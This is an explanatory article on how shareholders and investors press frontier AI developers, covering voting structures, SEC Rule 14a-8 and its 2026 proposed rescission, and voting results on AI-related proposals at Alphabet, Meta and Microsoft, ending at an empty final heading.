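# Shareholder and investor pressure on frontier AI developers

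## How investors can press an AI company

Investor pressure means using ownership, or the power to withhold money, to change what a company does. Shareholders and lenders used it against companies doing business in apartheid South Africa, and later against makers of nuclear weapons and producers of fossil fuels. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, a small number of them have used it against frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Six American companies matter most: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet (the parent of Google) and xAI, which Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX took over in February 2026.

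At the start of 2026, ordinary investors could buy shares in only three of the six companies. SpaceX joined the Nasdaq stock exchange in June and Anthropic followed in November, so only OpenAI is still privately held.

### Shares, money and votes

A share entitles its owner to a dividend if the company pays one and to a portion of the proceeds if someone buys the whole firm. Its price moves with expectations of profit. A share usually also gives its owner a vote at the annual meeting. Shareholders elect the directors and vote on a few other matters, such as mergers and executive pay. Managers decide which model to train and when to release it, without a shareholder vote. The directors hire and fire the top managers, so a shareholder who wants a different decision about AI has to influence the people who make it.

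Companies can issue shares with unequal voting rights, so an investor with a large stake may have few votes or none. Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, its Class B shares carry ten, and its Class C shares carry none. Insiders hold almost all of Class B. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a vendor of securities-filing data, puts Class C at 45% of all the company's shares. The fund manager BlackRock owns 6.7% of Alphabet by Simply Wall St's count and casts about 2.5% of the votes. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, holds about 13.5% of its shares and 60.8% of the votes, calculated from the share counts in Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters but no claim on profits, while its Class N shares carry the full claim on profits but no vote.

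### The means of pressure

The mildest form of pressure is engagement, in which investors talk privately with a company's managers or directors. Meta reported talks with more than 50 shareholders, who together held about 40% of its shares, and listed AI among the main topics. A fund might use such a meeting to ask why a model went on sale before outside testers had finished testing it, and a manager who expects the same question next quarter has some reason to let them finish. But the manager is free to disregard the question. Anita Dorett, who directs the Investor Alliance for Human Rights, complained in ESG Investor's *Racist Robots and the Rise of AI Activism* that the big technology companies can ignore investors and so "don't even care to have constructive dialogue with us".

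An investor who gets no answer in private can file a shareholder proposal, which is a short written request to the company. If the proposal qualifies, the company must print it in its voting papers and put it to all shareholders. Jonas Kron of Trillium Asset Management filed one with Alphabet in December 2023, after the company had ignored his attempts at talks. He asked the board to add oversight of AI to its audit committee's charter. Most such proposals are advisory, so the board may lawfully ignore one even if it wins a majority. A proposal can still work by embarrassing directors, who have to defend in print their refusal to publish, say, a report on training data. If many shareholders vote for the report, directors also have reason to fear losing their own seats.

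Investors can put pressure on individual directors by voting against them. At Alphabet, a nominee who fails to win a majority must offer to resign, and the board's governance committee then reviews the offer. Investors could target the director who chairs the committee responsible for AI risk, which would give that person a reason to demand better testing before the next release. Even a losing vote can embarrass a director if it is large enough to get press coverage.

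Dissatisfied shareholders can also nominate their own candidates for the board, which is called a proxy contest. Unlike a fund that only writes letters, a dissident who wins a seat sees internal test results, votes on budgets and helps decide whether the chief executive keeps the job. Proxy contests are expensive because they require lawyers and canvassing, and if one person holds most of the votes, dissidents cannot win without that person's consent.

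Shareholders don't need to win a vote to sue directors for breaching their duties to the company, or to sue the company for misleading the people who bought its stock. A suit over an AI accident could bring internal warnings about the model into open court, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to argue for disclosing a danger or delaying a launch. Complaining to a regulator costs less than suing. Four days after SpaceX listed, SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, about the listing documents. It complained that SpaceX had not mentioned the exodus of xAI's co-founders, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026).

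Divestment means selling a company's securities, or declining to buy them, because of what the company does. When a fund sells, another investor pays for the securities, so the company loses no money directly. The sale hurts the company only if it lowers the share price, because AI companies pay engineers and buy other firms partly in stock. If the price stayed low, managers might drop the project that the sellers objected to. Investors who sell their shares also give up their votes as shareholders.

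Investors can press a developer directly by refusing it new money, because the cash from issuing shares or borrowing goes to the company, which now spends most of it on computing power. Investors who acted together could make their money conditional on outside safety evaluations. They could also decline to invest, and the company would then have to train smaller models or train them later. The threat is stronger against a company that needs outside money. The Tech Portal put Anthropic's commitments to purchases and leases at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, against $131.8 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026. Alphabet, by contrast, took in $164.7 billion from its operations in 2025 and spent $45.7 billion buying back its own shares, although it too offered new stock in 2026.

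Investors find it hard to act together. Fortune (2026) reported that before SpaceX listed, a group of fund overseers wrote a letter objecting to a share structure that gives public shareholders little say. Musk kept the structure, and the offering still raised $75 billion.

### Who the investors are

The largest outside holders of the established companies are managers of index funds, chiefly Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street. An index fund buys every company in a list, in proportion to size, and its managers cannot sell a company's shares because they dislike its conduct. Nor can they refuse to buy them for that reason. Anthropic could qualify for the Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days, and funds that track the index would then have to own it regardless of its safety record. The managers can talk to companies and vote on shareholder proposals, and their votes decide whether a proposal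 looks like a fringe complaint or a serious one, but they seldom write proposals themselves.

Much smaller shareholders write the proposals. Of the ten shareholder proposals at Alphabet in 2026, *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* attributes six to church, labour and values-based investors. They included SOC, the pension plan of the United Church of Canada, and Mercy Investment Services, which invests for an order of Catholic nuns. The other four came from conservative groups. The AI proposal that drew the most votes, on the data Alphabet uses to train AI, came from one of these groups, the National Legal and Policy Center. Shareholders' concern about AI does not follow a simple left-right divide.

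Pension funds have their own interest in pressing companies, since they must pay benefits decades from now. Railpen, which invests the pensions of British railway workers, sometimes publishes its position before a shareholder meeting so that other shareholders can take note. Its *Pre-declaration* (2026) on Meta called for companies with unequal voting rights to publish voting results by share class, which would show how shareholders other than the founder had voted.

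Founders and employees are investors too. Founders often hold the deciding votes. Employees own a good deal of stock, but it gives them little power. Alphabet gives its staff Class C shares, which have no votes, and Anthropic has created a class of employee shares that carry votes only on certain limited matters. Employees probably get most of their leverage from being able to leave.

Some investors are strategic backers, meaning they are also a developer's suppliers, customers or partners. Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic, according to the final prospectus, as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). None of that stock carries votes, but they hardly need votes to press the company because Anthropic is tied to them commercially. It has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion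 with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Sales through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A backer in that position could press a developer harder than any church fund could. But it earns more when the developer buys more computing, so it has little reason to ask for slower or smaller training runs.

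The table shows ownership as of December 2026. The percentages for xAI and OpenAI need some care. Musk's 85.1% comes from Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) and predates the sale of new shares, though SpaceX's *S-1/A* states that he keeps control of shareholder votes after the sale. OpenAI publishes no list of its owners, so SoftBank's stake comes from a reconstructed spreadsheet that an investor posted on X in spring 2026, described in Particle.news' *Leaked OpenAI Cap Table Shows Microsoft’s 17x Gain*. The spreadsheet's figure for Microsoft matches the one Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*. OpenAI's chair, Taylor, says in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit remains in control.

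| Developer | Listed or private | Who holds control | Main outside owners | Source of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Listed | No one holder; one vote per share | Index-fund managers, led by Vanguard and BlackRock | No figures given |
| Alphabet | Listed | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, 52.7% of votes | Vanguard 7.9%, BlackRock 6.7%, State Street 3.4% of shares | *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*; Simply Wall St |
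| Meta | Listed | Mark Zuckerberg, 60.8% of votes | BlackRock 7.2% and Fidelity 6.1% of Class A shares; Vanguard's funds | Meta |
| xAI | Listed as part of SpaceX since 12 June 2026 | Elon Musk, 85.1% of votes before the listing | Public holders of one-vote shares | Axios; Bloomberg Government |
| Anthropic | Listed since 19 November 2026 | Founders' company, 50.1% of general votes; a separate trust elects four of seven directors | Amazon 14.6%, Google 13.4% of shares, all without votes | Lichtenberg; The Tech Portal |
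| OpenAI | Private | OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | Microsoft about 27%, SoftBank about 12% | Nolan; Particle.news |

The Meta row has no percentage for Vanguard because Vanguard reorganised in January 2026 and its subsidiaries now report their holdings separately. In 2024, when it last reported as one holder, it managed about 186 million Meta shares, more than BlackRock.

### What "AI risk" has meant

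Shareholder proposals on AI have mostly addressed issues such as worker rights and misinformation, rather than the risk that a system might escape human control or help someone kill on a large scale, which is what people who worry about advanced AI often mean by "AI risk". In 2024 the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, a coalition of religious and other investors, counted 14 AI resolutions, mostly at the big technology companies. According to ESG Investor, they covered governance, human and worker rights, misinformation and diversity. Nadira Narine of the coalition first discussed the people who label training data, citing a contractor to OpenAI in Kenya that reportedly paid as little as $1.32 an hour for work that included watching violent and sexual material. She then discussed jobs lost to automation and prejudice in the models' output.

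The range of investor requests has since widened. Trillium (2026) asked Alphabet to stress-test its plans for meeting its 2030 climate goals, arguing that data centres are driving up demand for electricity. Inspire Investing, a conservative fund manager, asked Alphabet about the water its AI work consumes. Other items on the same ballot covered AI-generated misinformation, user privacy and training data. None was specifically about loss of control or mass-casualty misuse. The closest was the request to add AI oversight to the audit committee's charter, by then led by the United Church of Canada's pension plan, but directors could satisfy it without discussing catastrophic risks.

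A vote for a report on training data is therefore weak evidence that shareholders want safer frontier models. Some filers do see a link: Lydia Kuykendall of Mercy Investment Services argued that guardrails against present harms would also protect against "long-term existential risks". That may be true of practices such as testing before release and reporting to the board, but it is harder to see how a report on water use would help.

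Companies also say little about existential risk when they address investors. The blogger thezvi closely read the relevant parts of Anthropic's filing for *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and found only short mentions of it, even though Anthropic talks about existential risk more than any other developer.

### The case for investor campaigns on AI safety

In spring 2023, a group of academics and entrepreneurs, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development, but nobody paused. Some organisers in the AI safety movement have tried a different approach, corporate campaigns, in which activists press particular companies rather than wait for legislation. They have sought investors' support for demands that AI developers and their chip suppliers adopt safety practices.

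Supporters of shareholder pressure start from the weakness of the alternatives. Kron pointed to US Supreme Court rulings that had cut back the power of federal agencies, which he thought made new AI rules less likely. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Shareholder AI activism* treats shareholder activism as a complement to ethics principles, regulation and open sourcing, and notes that it has pushed public companies towards responsible policies before. Shareholders also have a standing that outside critics lack because directors answer to them, at least formally. And a pension fund invested across the whole economy would suffer from an AI disaster wherever it began, so it has a financial reason to care about harms that a single company's accounts leave out.

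Advocates of investor pressure accept much of the sceptics' case. According to the Oxford project's summary, early efforts, including some by the Church of England, failed because of technology companies' voting structures. Investors who spoke to ESG Investor thought governments held the real power.

It is also unclear what investors want. In February 2023, Alphabet rushed out its chatbot Bard, the bot made errors in its launch demonstration, and the company lost about $100 billion in market value. Kron then turned his attention to AI, taking the episode as proof that the board needed to watch it more closely. A manager could just as easily have concluded that shareholders punish a company for falling behind OpenAI, and sped up AI development.

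## The legal right to put a proposal to the vote, and its contraction since 2025

Alphabet's managers ignored Jonas Kron's requests for talks, but they had to deal with his proposal on AI oversight because SEC Rule 14a-8 requires companies to print qualifying shareholder proposals. The first version of the rule dates from 1942. In September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish the rule, and its staff had already stopped ruling on which proposals qualify.

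### How the rule works

To file a proposal, a shareholder must have held at least $2,000 of stock for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one year. The stock must carry a vote on the proposal, which rules out Alphabet's Class C shares. The waiting periods also delay proposals from new shareholders at newly listed companies. Someone who first bought SpaceX shares at the June 2026 listing cannot file until June 2027 with $25,000 of stock, or until 2029 with $2,000. Each person may submit one proposal per meeting, of at most 500 words.

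The company can then try to exclude the proposal. The rule allows this on 13 grounds and puts the burden of proof on the company (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *In A Historic Change, SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8*, 2026). For example, a company may exclude a proposal that it has already substantially carried out, or one that duplicates another on the same ballot. The ground that companies used most in 2024 was "ordinary business", according to *Statement On Staff Legal Bulletin 14M* (2025) by Crenshaw, then an SEC commissioner. This ground leaves routine decisions, such as which supplier to use, to managers. A proposal on a routine subject can still go to a vote if it raises a policy question that goes beyond day-to-day business. Even then, the company can exclude it for micromanagement if it dictates details that shareholders are poorly placed to judge.

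The rule encourages shareholders to ask for reports, and it makes the proposals that would constrain a developer most directly the easiest to exclude. For example, Alphabet could probably exclude a proposal to delay its next Gemini model until a named laboratory has run a particular set of tests for 90 days, because the proposal fixes the tester, the method and the timetable for a product launch. Alphabet would find it much harder to exclude a request that the board report on how it oversees the risk that the company's models could help someone build a weapon, because that risk is a serious public question tied to its main products and the board could decide what to examine.

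Tulipshare, a British shareholder advocacy group, asked Apple for a report on how AI and growing use of data centres might affect its long-term energy strategy. Apple called even this request micromanagement, and the proposal never reached a vote, according to *Apple Shareholders Stunted* (Grogan-Fenn, 2026). Yet shareholders at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta voted in 2026 on requests about data centres and climate targets.

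A company can exclude a proposal if shareholders voted on substantially the same subject within the last three years and the latest version won less than 5% of the votes. The threshold rises to 15% if shareholders have voted on the subject twice in five years, and to 25% after three votes. Alphabet could therefore exclude new proposals on two AI subjects in 2027. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) puts support for AI oversight by the audit committee at 3.7%, below the 5% threshold. The proposal on training data won 12.4% in 2025, which was enough after one vote, but its 12.3% in 2026 was below the 15% required after two.

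Founders' votes count towards these percentages. If Zuckerberg casts his 60.8% of Meta's votes against a proposal and everyone else votes, the filer needs about 38% of the remaining votes to reach the 15% threshold and 64% to reach the 25% threshold.

Until late 2025, SEC staff settled most disputes over exclusion. Patomak's *A New Chapter for Shareholder Proposals* explains that a company had to notify the SEC and the filer 80 days before filing its voting papers. The company usually asked the staff for a "no-action letter", in which they agreed that it had grounds to exclude the proposal and said they would not seek to punish it. If the staff disagreed, the company normally printed the proposal. The letters did not bind a court, but A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026) notes that both sides generally treated the staff's view as final. This suited small filers, who could get a decision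 from a neutral official without suing.

### The SEC's staff withdraw

The SEC first made exclusion easier in February 2025, when its staff issued guidance, Staff Legal Bulletin 14M, that largely restored older, stricter readings of the ordinary-business ground. Crenshaw objected to the timing because shareholders had already submitted their proposals for that year and could not redraft them, while companies could still revise their requests to exclude them.

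On 17 November 2025 the SEC staff announced that they would stop ruling on companies' requests to exclude shareholder proposals for the coming season of annual meetings, except where a proposal might be improper under state law. They cited a shortage of resources after the autumn government shutdown and the large body of existing guidance (Zepralka, Perry and colleagues, 2026, *The 2026 Proxy Season*).

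Companies still had to give notice, and they could ask for a letter of "no objection". According to McDermott's *SEC steps back from the shareholder proposal game*, a company could get one just by stating without qualification that it had a reasonable basis for excluding the proposal. A&O Shearman likens the procedure to a rubber stamp, and a count by Zepralka and colleagues supports the comparison. Of about 191 notices, 158 received a no-objection reply, companies withdrew 18, and in the other 15 cases the company did not ask for a reply.

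SEC staff withdrew completely from Rule 14a-8 review on 14 August 2026. They stopped issuing even no-objection letters and dropped the exception for state law, according to Keel, May and colleagues in *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*.

A filer who disputes an exclusion can now challenge it only in court. Filers brought six such lawsuits in the 2026 season, after some 50 years with hardly any. A&O Shearman reports that three were settled, one went in the filer's favor and two went essentially in the companies' favor, though one of those two is still pending. In one settled case, several New York pension funds sued AT&T over a proposal on workforce diversity data, and AT&T soon agreed to include it in its proxy statement. That result is encouraging for pension funds with lawyers, but a smaller filer, such as an order of nuns, might reasonably decide that a vote it expects to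 lose is not worth a lawsuit.

### Fewer proposals, but no wave of exclusions

By 15 June 2026, companies across the market had included 66% of known shareholder proposals in their voting papers, up from 59% a year earlier, according to Reuters figures cited in IR Impact's *SEC steps back as proxy referee* (2026). Some investors had feared that companies would exclude far more proposals once the SEC stepped back from reviewing these decisions.

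But shareholders filed fewer proposals. Zepralka and colleagues count about 789 submissions in 2026, down from 951 in 2025. A&O Shearman, using a different base, counts 627, down 19%. In its figures, social and environmental proposals each fell by about a third, while corporate governance proposals rose by about a fifth. It suggests that filers may have moved away from subjects that companies could easily exclude. If so, the inclusion rate doesn't capture the full effect, because it leaves out proposals that discouraged shareholders never filed.

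AI proposals went against the trend. Zepralka and colleagues counted 12 in 2024, 18 in 2025 and 20 in 2026, and on average about 90% of them reached a vote.

The staff's decision to stop ruling on exclusion requests probably helped Amazon a good deal, but it made little visible difference at Alphabet and Meta. In 2025, when the staff still ruled, Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals. The staff agreed on five, filers withdrew three, and four went on the ballot. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none reached the vote. Alphabet filed one exclusion notice in each year, while Meta filed two in 2025 and none in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. Perhaps companies whose founders can outvote all other shareholders have less reason to keep proposals off the ballot.

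Apple's ballot carried six shareholder proposals in 2024, four in 2025 and one in 2026. The 2026 ballot was the first since 2023 without a proposal on AI. In 2024, a request for a report on Apple's use of AI won more than 36% of the vote. The SEC's withdrawal does not explain all of the decline. Grogan-Fenn reports that two conservative groups dropped their proposals after reaching agreements with Apple.

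### The plan to abolish the rule

On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8. *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (release 34-106383, 2026) would leave the role of shareholder proposals to state law and each company's governing documents.

The release would also change Rule 14a-4, which matters to shareholders who send out their own proxy cards. At present, if such a shareholder solicits holders of enough shares to carry a proposal, the company cannot vote the shares of those who returned the company's card without instructions on that proposal. The change would let the company vote those shares if it briefly described the proposal, said how it intended to vote and provided a box for shareholders who object. In *Lobby Day*, a set of talking points against the plan, McRitchie (2026) complains that this would treat silence as consent.

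The SEC's main argument for rescinding Rule 14a-8 is that it now believes it has no legal power to decide which subjects shareholders may vote on. Section 14(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 lets it regulate how companies solicit shareholders' votes, but SEC chairman Atkins (2026) argues in *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8, Amend Rule 14a-4* that Congress never granted it power over the subjects of those votes, and that the question belongs to the states. The SEC does not accept the rule's age as a justification, because "longevity is not a substitute for legal authority" (quoted in the National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Rule 14a-8*). A&O Shearman calls this rationale startling, since it implies that the SEC has exceeded its powers for decades, and expects someone to challenge a rescission in court.

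The public could comment until 20 November, and the SEC had not taken a final vote by 1 December. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8* (2026) describes approval as likely because all the sitting commissioners are Republicans. McRitchie warns that the vote could come before the 2027 season. A&O Shearman thinks the 2027 season will probably run under the existing rule, though again without staff rulings.

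The SEC has also made it easier for large investors not to vote. On 2 December it told investment advisers that they may agree with clients to abstain, or to copy the votes of other shareholders, according to Newsfile's *SEC Publishes Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities for Investment Advisers* (2026). If index-fund managers made such agreements, even proposals that reached the ballot would receive fewer of the large outside votes that directors take seriously.

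### The argument over small shareholders

Critics of the rule object first to its cost. The SEC estimates that rescinding it would save about $39.6 million a year, or roughly $49,000 per proposal. Managers and lawyers have to deal with every proposal, and few pass. Zepralka and colleagues found that 36 of the 425 proposals that had gone to a vote in the 2026 season won a majority, compared with 68 of 570 in 2025, and that none of the winning proposals was about AI.

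Critics also object to who files proposals. A shareholder with $2,000 in a company worth trillions loses almost nothing if a proposal wastes everyone's time, and SEC commissioner Hester Peirce has said that filers should have a "meaningful economic stake". Filers withdraw so many proposals that the SEC suspects many of them of using the rule to extract concessions from managers rather than to consult their fellow shareholders, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescission Of Rule 14a-8* (2026).

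The cost argument is weak for frontier AI developers, though stronger for small companies. At the SEC's average cost per proposal, the ten proposals on Alphabet's 2026 ballot would have cost about $490,000, a trivial sum for a company of its size. A filer with a small stake also doesn't gain much power over other owners, because it only puts the proposal on the ballot, and shareholders then vote according to the shares they hold.

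McRitchie's main complaint about the SEC's calculations is that they put no dollar value on the rule's benefits. He cites research by Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe that links passing a governance proposal to a 1.3% share price gain beyond what market movements would predict. That finding is a reason to count benefits, but it provides little evidence about AI proposals, which typically ask for reports and lose by wide margins.

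Low support is a more serious objection, although founders' votes lower the figures at Alphabet and Meta. The strength of this objection depends largely on how one regards proposals that never reach a vote because the company gave the filer something. The SEC sees such bargains as a departure from the rule's purpose, while a filer who wanted the company to change would see them as the best possible result.

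Atkins rejects raising the minimum stake to deal with frivolous filers, arguing that adjusting the thresholds would keep the SEC entangled in matters of state law. A petition described by ESG Dive asked the SEC to consider keeping the federal rule and ending only the staff's letters. *SEC Told Axing Proposal Rule Could Spur Shareholder Suits* (Corso, 2026) reports that some commenters on the plan warned that companies might face more shareholder lawsuits without the rule.

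### What state law would leave in place

Without the federal rule, shareholders could still raise proposals at annual meetings, subject to state law and the company's bylaws, but the company would no longer have to include them in its proxy materials. A filer would have to meet the company's own deadlines and pay to send separate proxy materials to other shareholders. The SEC argues that electronic delivery has made this more practical, while the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner expects the process to add expense and complexity.

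A determined filer could send out its own voting card, listing the company's board candidates alongside its proposal, so that shareholders could use that card for the whole meeting. A company that feared losing votes to the rival card might then choose to print the proposal on its own card, according to Mondaq. This tactic seems more likely to help a large pension fund with a popular proposal than a church fund whose last proposal won 4% of the vote.

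Delaware, where many large American companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated, has no statute that requires a company to print shareholders' proposals or sets a minimum stake for filing them. It leaves these matters largely to bylaws, which boards can often change without a shareholder vote. Lawyers expect Delaware to amend its law if the SEC goes ahead.

Since 2025, Texas law has let companies shut out most small filers by accepting proposals only from shareholders who have held $1 million of stock or 3% of the voting shares, whichever is less, for at least six months. At companies that adopt these limits, the filer must also solicit holders of at least 67% of the voting power. Mondaq's *SEC Proxy Proposals Could Strengthen The Case For Texas Incorporation* says that few companies have adopted the limits so far, but that they could matter much more if the federal rule disappears.

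SpaceX moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024, so the option is open to it. For a company of its size, the lower figure would be $1 million, 500 times the smallest stake that the federal rule accepts. Before the listing, Musk alone held more than the 67% of votes that a filer would have to canvass. If he still does, a filer could apparently meet that requirement by contacting only him, but his votes would then defeat the proposal.

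Microsoft, a Washington state corporation, has agreed to keep its existing ownership thresholds for filing proposals through 2027, whatever the SEC does, according to Reuters' *Microsoft to keep shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026). It made the agreement with Paul Chesser of the National Legal and Policy Center, the conservative group behind the training-data proposal at Alphabet. The terms Reuters reported concern who may file and do not stop Microsoft from excluding a proposal because of its subject. Chesser wants other companies to follow and has similar requests pending at Oracle and Procter & Gamble. On 28 August, Procter & Gamble's board urged shareholders to vote against his request, partly because the SEC had not yet proposed any change to the rule, which it did on 16 September.

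## The voting record on AI proposals at Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta

Shareholders have voted on AI at the big technology companies every year since 2023, and none of the proposals in the table below won as much as 30%. Glass Lewis, a proxy adviser (a firm that advises institutional investors on how to vote), calculates that average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. Much of the fall seems to come from changes in what filers asked for, since support hardly moved where they put the same request to the same company in both 2025 and 2026.

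### The results from 2023 to 2026

US companies report their vote counts in a Form 8-K filing. Support here means votes for a proposal as a share of votes for and against, excluding abstentions. Alphabet's percentages for 2023 to 2025 are calculated from the counts in its *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023), *Form 8-K* (2024) and *Form 8-K* (2025). The 2026 percentages use the counts in *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*, which gives slightly lower percentages because it counts abstentions in the total.

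Meta's 2023 percentage is calculated from the vote counts in its *Form 8-K* (2023). PRI, an investor network, reports the two 2025 percentages in *Report on AI data usage oversight at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* and *Report on risks of deepfakes in online child exploitation at Meta*. The 2026 Meta results are from CorpGov's *Meta AGM Results*. The Microsoft figures are from a source on the filers' side, Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). A dash means these sources do not name the filer.

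| Year | Company | Proponent | Request | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Alphabet | – | Human rights assessment of targeted advertising | 18.0% |
| 2023 | Alphabet | – | Disclosures about its algorithms | 17.0% |
| 2023 | Alphabet | – | Human rights assessment of where it puts data centres | 13.1% |
| 2023 | Meta | – | Human rights assessment of targeted advertising | 17.0% |
| 2024 | Alphabet | – | Human rights assessment of AI-driven targeted advertising | 18.6% |
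| 2024 | Alphabet | – | Report on misinformation from generative AI | 17.6% |
| 2024 | Alphabet | Trillium | Board oversight of AI | 7.4% |
| 2025 | Alphabet | – | Human rights assessment of AI-driven targeted advertising | 14.3% |
| 2025 | Alphabet | National Legal and Policy Center | Report on oversight of the data used for AI | 12.4% |
| 2025 | Alphabet | – | Disclosure on climate goals | 8.2% |
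| 2025 | Alphabet | – | Report on discrimination in generative AI | 0.5% |
| 2025 | Meta | National Legal and Policy Center | Report on oversight of the data used for AI | 9.9% |
| 2025 | Meta | – | Report on deepfakes in online child exploitation | 6.5% |
| 2025 | Microsoft | – | Human rights assessment of data centres in countries such as Saudi Arabia | Over 27% |
| 2025 | Microsoft | 60 shareholders | Report on whether customers misuse its AI and cloud services | Over 26% |
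| 2026 | Alphabet | National Legal and Policy Center | Report on oversight of the data used for AI | 12.3% |
| 2026 | Alphabet | Vancity Investment Management | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% |
| 2026 | Alphabet | Trillium | Disclosure on climate goals and data centres' demand for power | 7.4% |
| 2026 | Alphabet | United Church of Canada's pension plan | AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | 3.7% |
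| 2026 | Alphabet | Inspire Investing | Report on water use and AI | 1.5% |
| 2026 | Meta | National Legal and Policy Center | Report on oversight of the data used for AI | 10.2% |
| 2026 | Meta | As You Sow | Climate commitments and data centres | 6.9% |
| 2026 | Meta | – | Data protection and generative AI chatbots | 6.6% |

The table omits Microsoft's December 2023 and 2024 meetings and Meta's 2024 meeting, so Alphabet is the only one of the three companies with votes listed for every year.

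The table includes the 2023 proposals, although none had AI in its title, because the systems that choose advertisements and rank content are a form of AI and because the filers soon described them that way. Shareholders requested a human rights assessment of Alphabet's "targeted ad policies" in 2023 and of its "AI-driven targeted ad policies" in 2024. Support barely changed with the new wording, rising from 18.0% to 18.6%.

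### Microsoft's higher numbers

Microsoft's two 2025 results are the highest in the table, partly because the company has no founder with a controlling vote.

In one proposal, filers asked Microsoft to report on how well it checks whether customers, including armies, use its AI and cloud services to abuse human rights. According to Investor Advocates for Social Justice, the filers cited the discovery that an Israeli military unit had stored mass surveillance data on Palestinians in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The 60 filers held about $80 million of stock in a company worth trillions, so nearly all of the 26% support came from investors who had no part in writing the proposal.

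A similar proposal did much worse at Alphabet in the same year. It asked for a report on how the company checks for human rights risks in conflict-affected and high-risk areas, and received 4.5% of the vote. Excluding the founders' votes would raise that to only about 14%. The Azure case may explain some of the remaining gap, since the shareholders who filed the Microsoft proposal could point to a specific customer and a specific misuse that journalists had already documented.

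The Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, an order of Catholic sisters, has filed the Microsoft proposal again with 55 other shareholders. This time the group holds more than $300 million of stock. Microsoft's shareholders are due to vote on 8 December 2026 on this proposal and three others that the board opposes.

### Alphabet's ballot in 2026

Five of the ten shareholder proposals at Alphabet's meeting on 5 June 2026 concerned AI or the data centres that run it. The National Legal and Policy Center's proposal received the most support, with 12.3% of the vote, or about 38% excluding the votes of founders and other insiders. The group wanted a report on the risks to the company and to public welfare from "unethical or improper usage of external data" in building and running AI. The proposal could appeal both to conservatives who distrust big technology companies and to progressives who worry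 about privacy or authors' copyright.

Vancity Investment Management's proposal for a report on the material risks of AI-generated misinformation received 9.3% of the vote. Trillium's climate proposal received 7.4%, the proposal on AI oversight by the audit committee received 3.7%, and Inspire Investing's proposal on water received 1.5%.

The board opposed all five for much the same reason, arguing that Alphabet already does or publishes what the filer wants. On misinformation, it cited governance based on the company's AI Principles, and on water, its sustainability reports. On oversight, it cited its directors' technical knowledge and a Risk and Compliance Committee it set up in October 2025.

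The low vote on oversight is surprising because shareholders usually give more support to proposals about how a board works than to proposals about social issues. Glass Lewis suggests that investors are reluctant to override a board unless the filer has identified a clear problem and a sensible solution, and that some may think audit committees already have too much to do. Both explanations are plausible. A shareholder who wanted directors to watch AI more closely could still have voted no because they preferred to give the work to the new risk committee. The 3.7% is therefore a poor measure of how many shareholders care about AI oversight.

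At Amazon, which is not one of the three companies but is included in Glass Lewis' averages, a proposal for a worker-oriented AI advisory council won only 0.001% of the vote.

### What a vote share measures

Shareholders vote on the specific text of a proposal, and the ballot does not record their reasons. Someone who votes against a report on misinformation may think the risk is trivial or that the company has already published enough. A fund that votes for a proposal may be worried about lawsuits over training data or about harm to the public.

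A few large holders can also change the result substantially. BlackRock casts about 2.5% of Alphabet's votes, or roughly 350 million. A typical proposal there draws about 12.3 billion votes for and against, so BlackRock could move support by almost three percentage points by switching its vote. A rise from 9% to 12% might therefore reflect a change by one large holder or by thousands of investors.

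The same arithmetic sometimes shows how a large holder voted. Inspire's water proposal won about 185 million votes, fewer than BlackRock alone casts, so BlackRock cannot have voted all its shares for it.

Some proposals get almost no votes because of how they reach the meeting. In 2025 a shareholder proposed a report on preloading AI apps on Android phones, but raised it at Alphabet's meeting itself rather than in the voting papers. Alphabet reported 342 votes for and 12.5 billion against. Most shareholders vote in advance on the company's card, which presumably did not list this proposal. The result gives some idea of how little support filers could expect if companies no longer had to print their proposals.

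Vote percentages are most informative for comparing the same request at the same company from year to year. The founders' share of the votes and the text of the proposal then change little, so a change in the result is more likely to reflect a change in investors' views. Comparing Microsoft's 26% with Alphabet's 12% is much less useful.

### Why support fell

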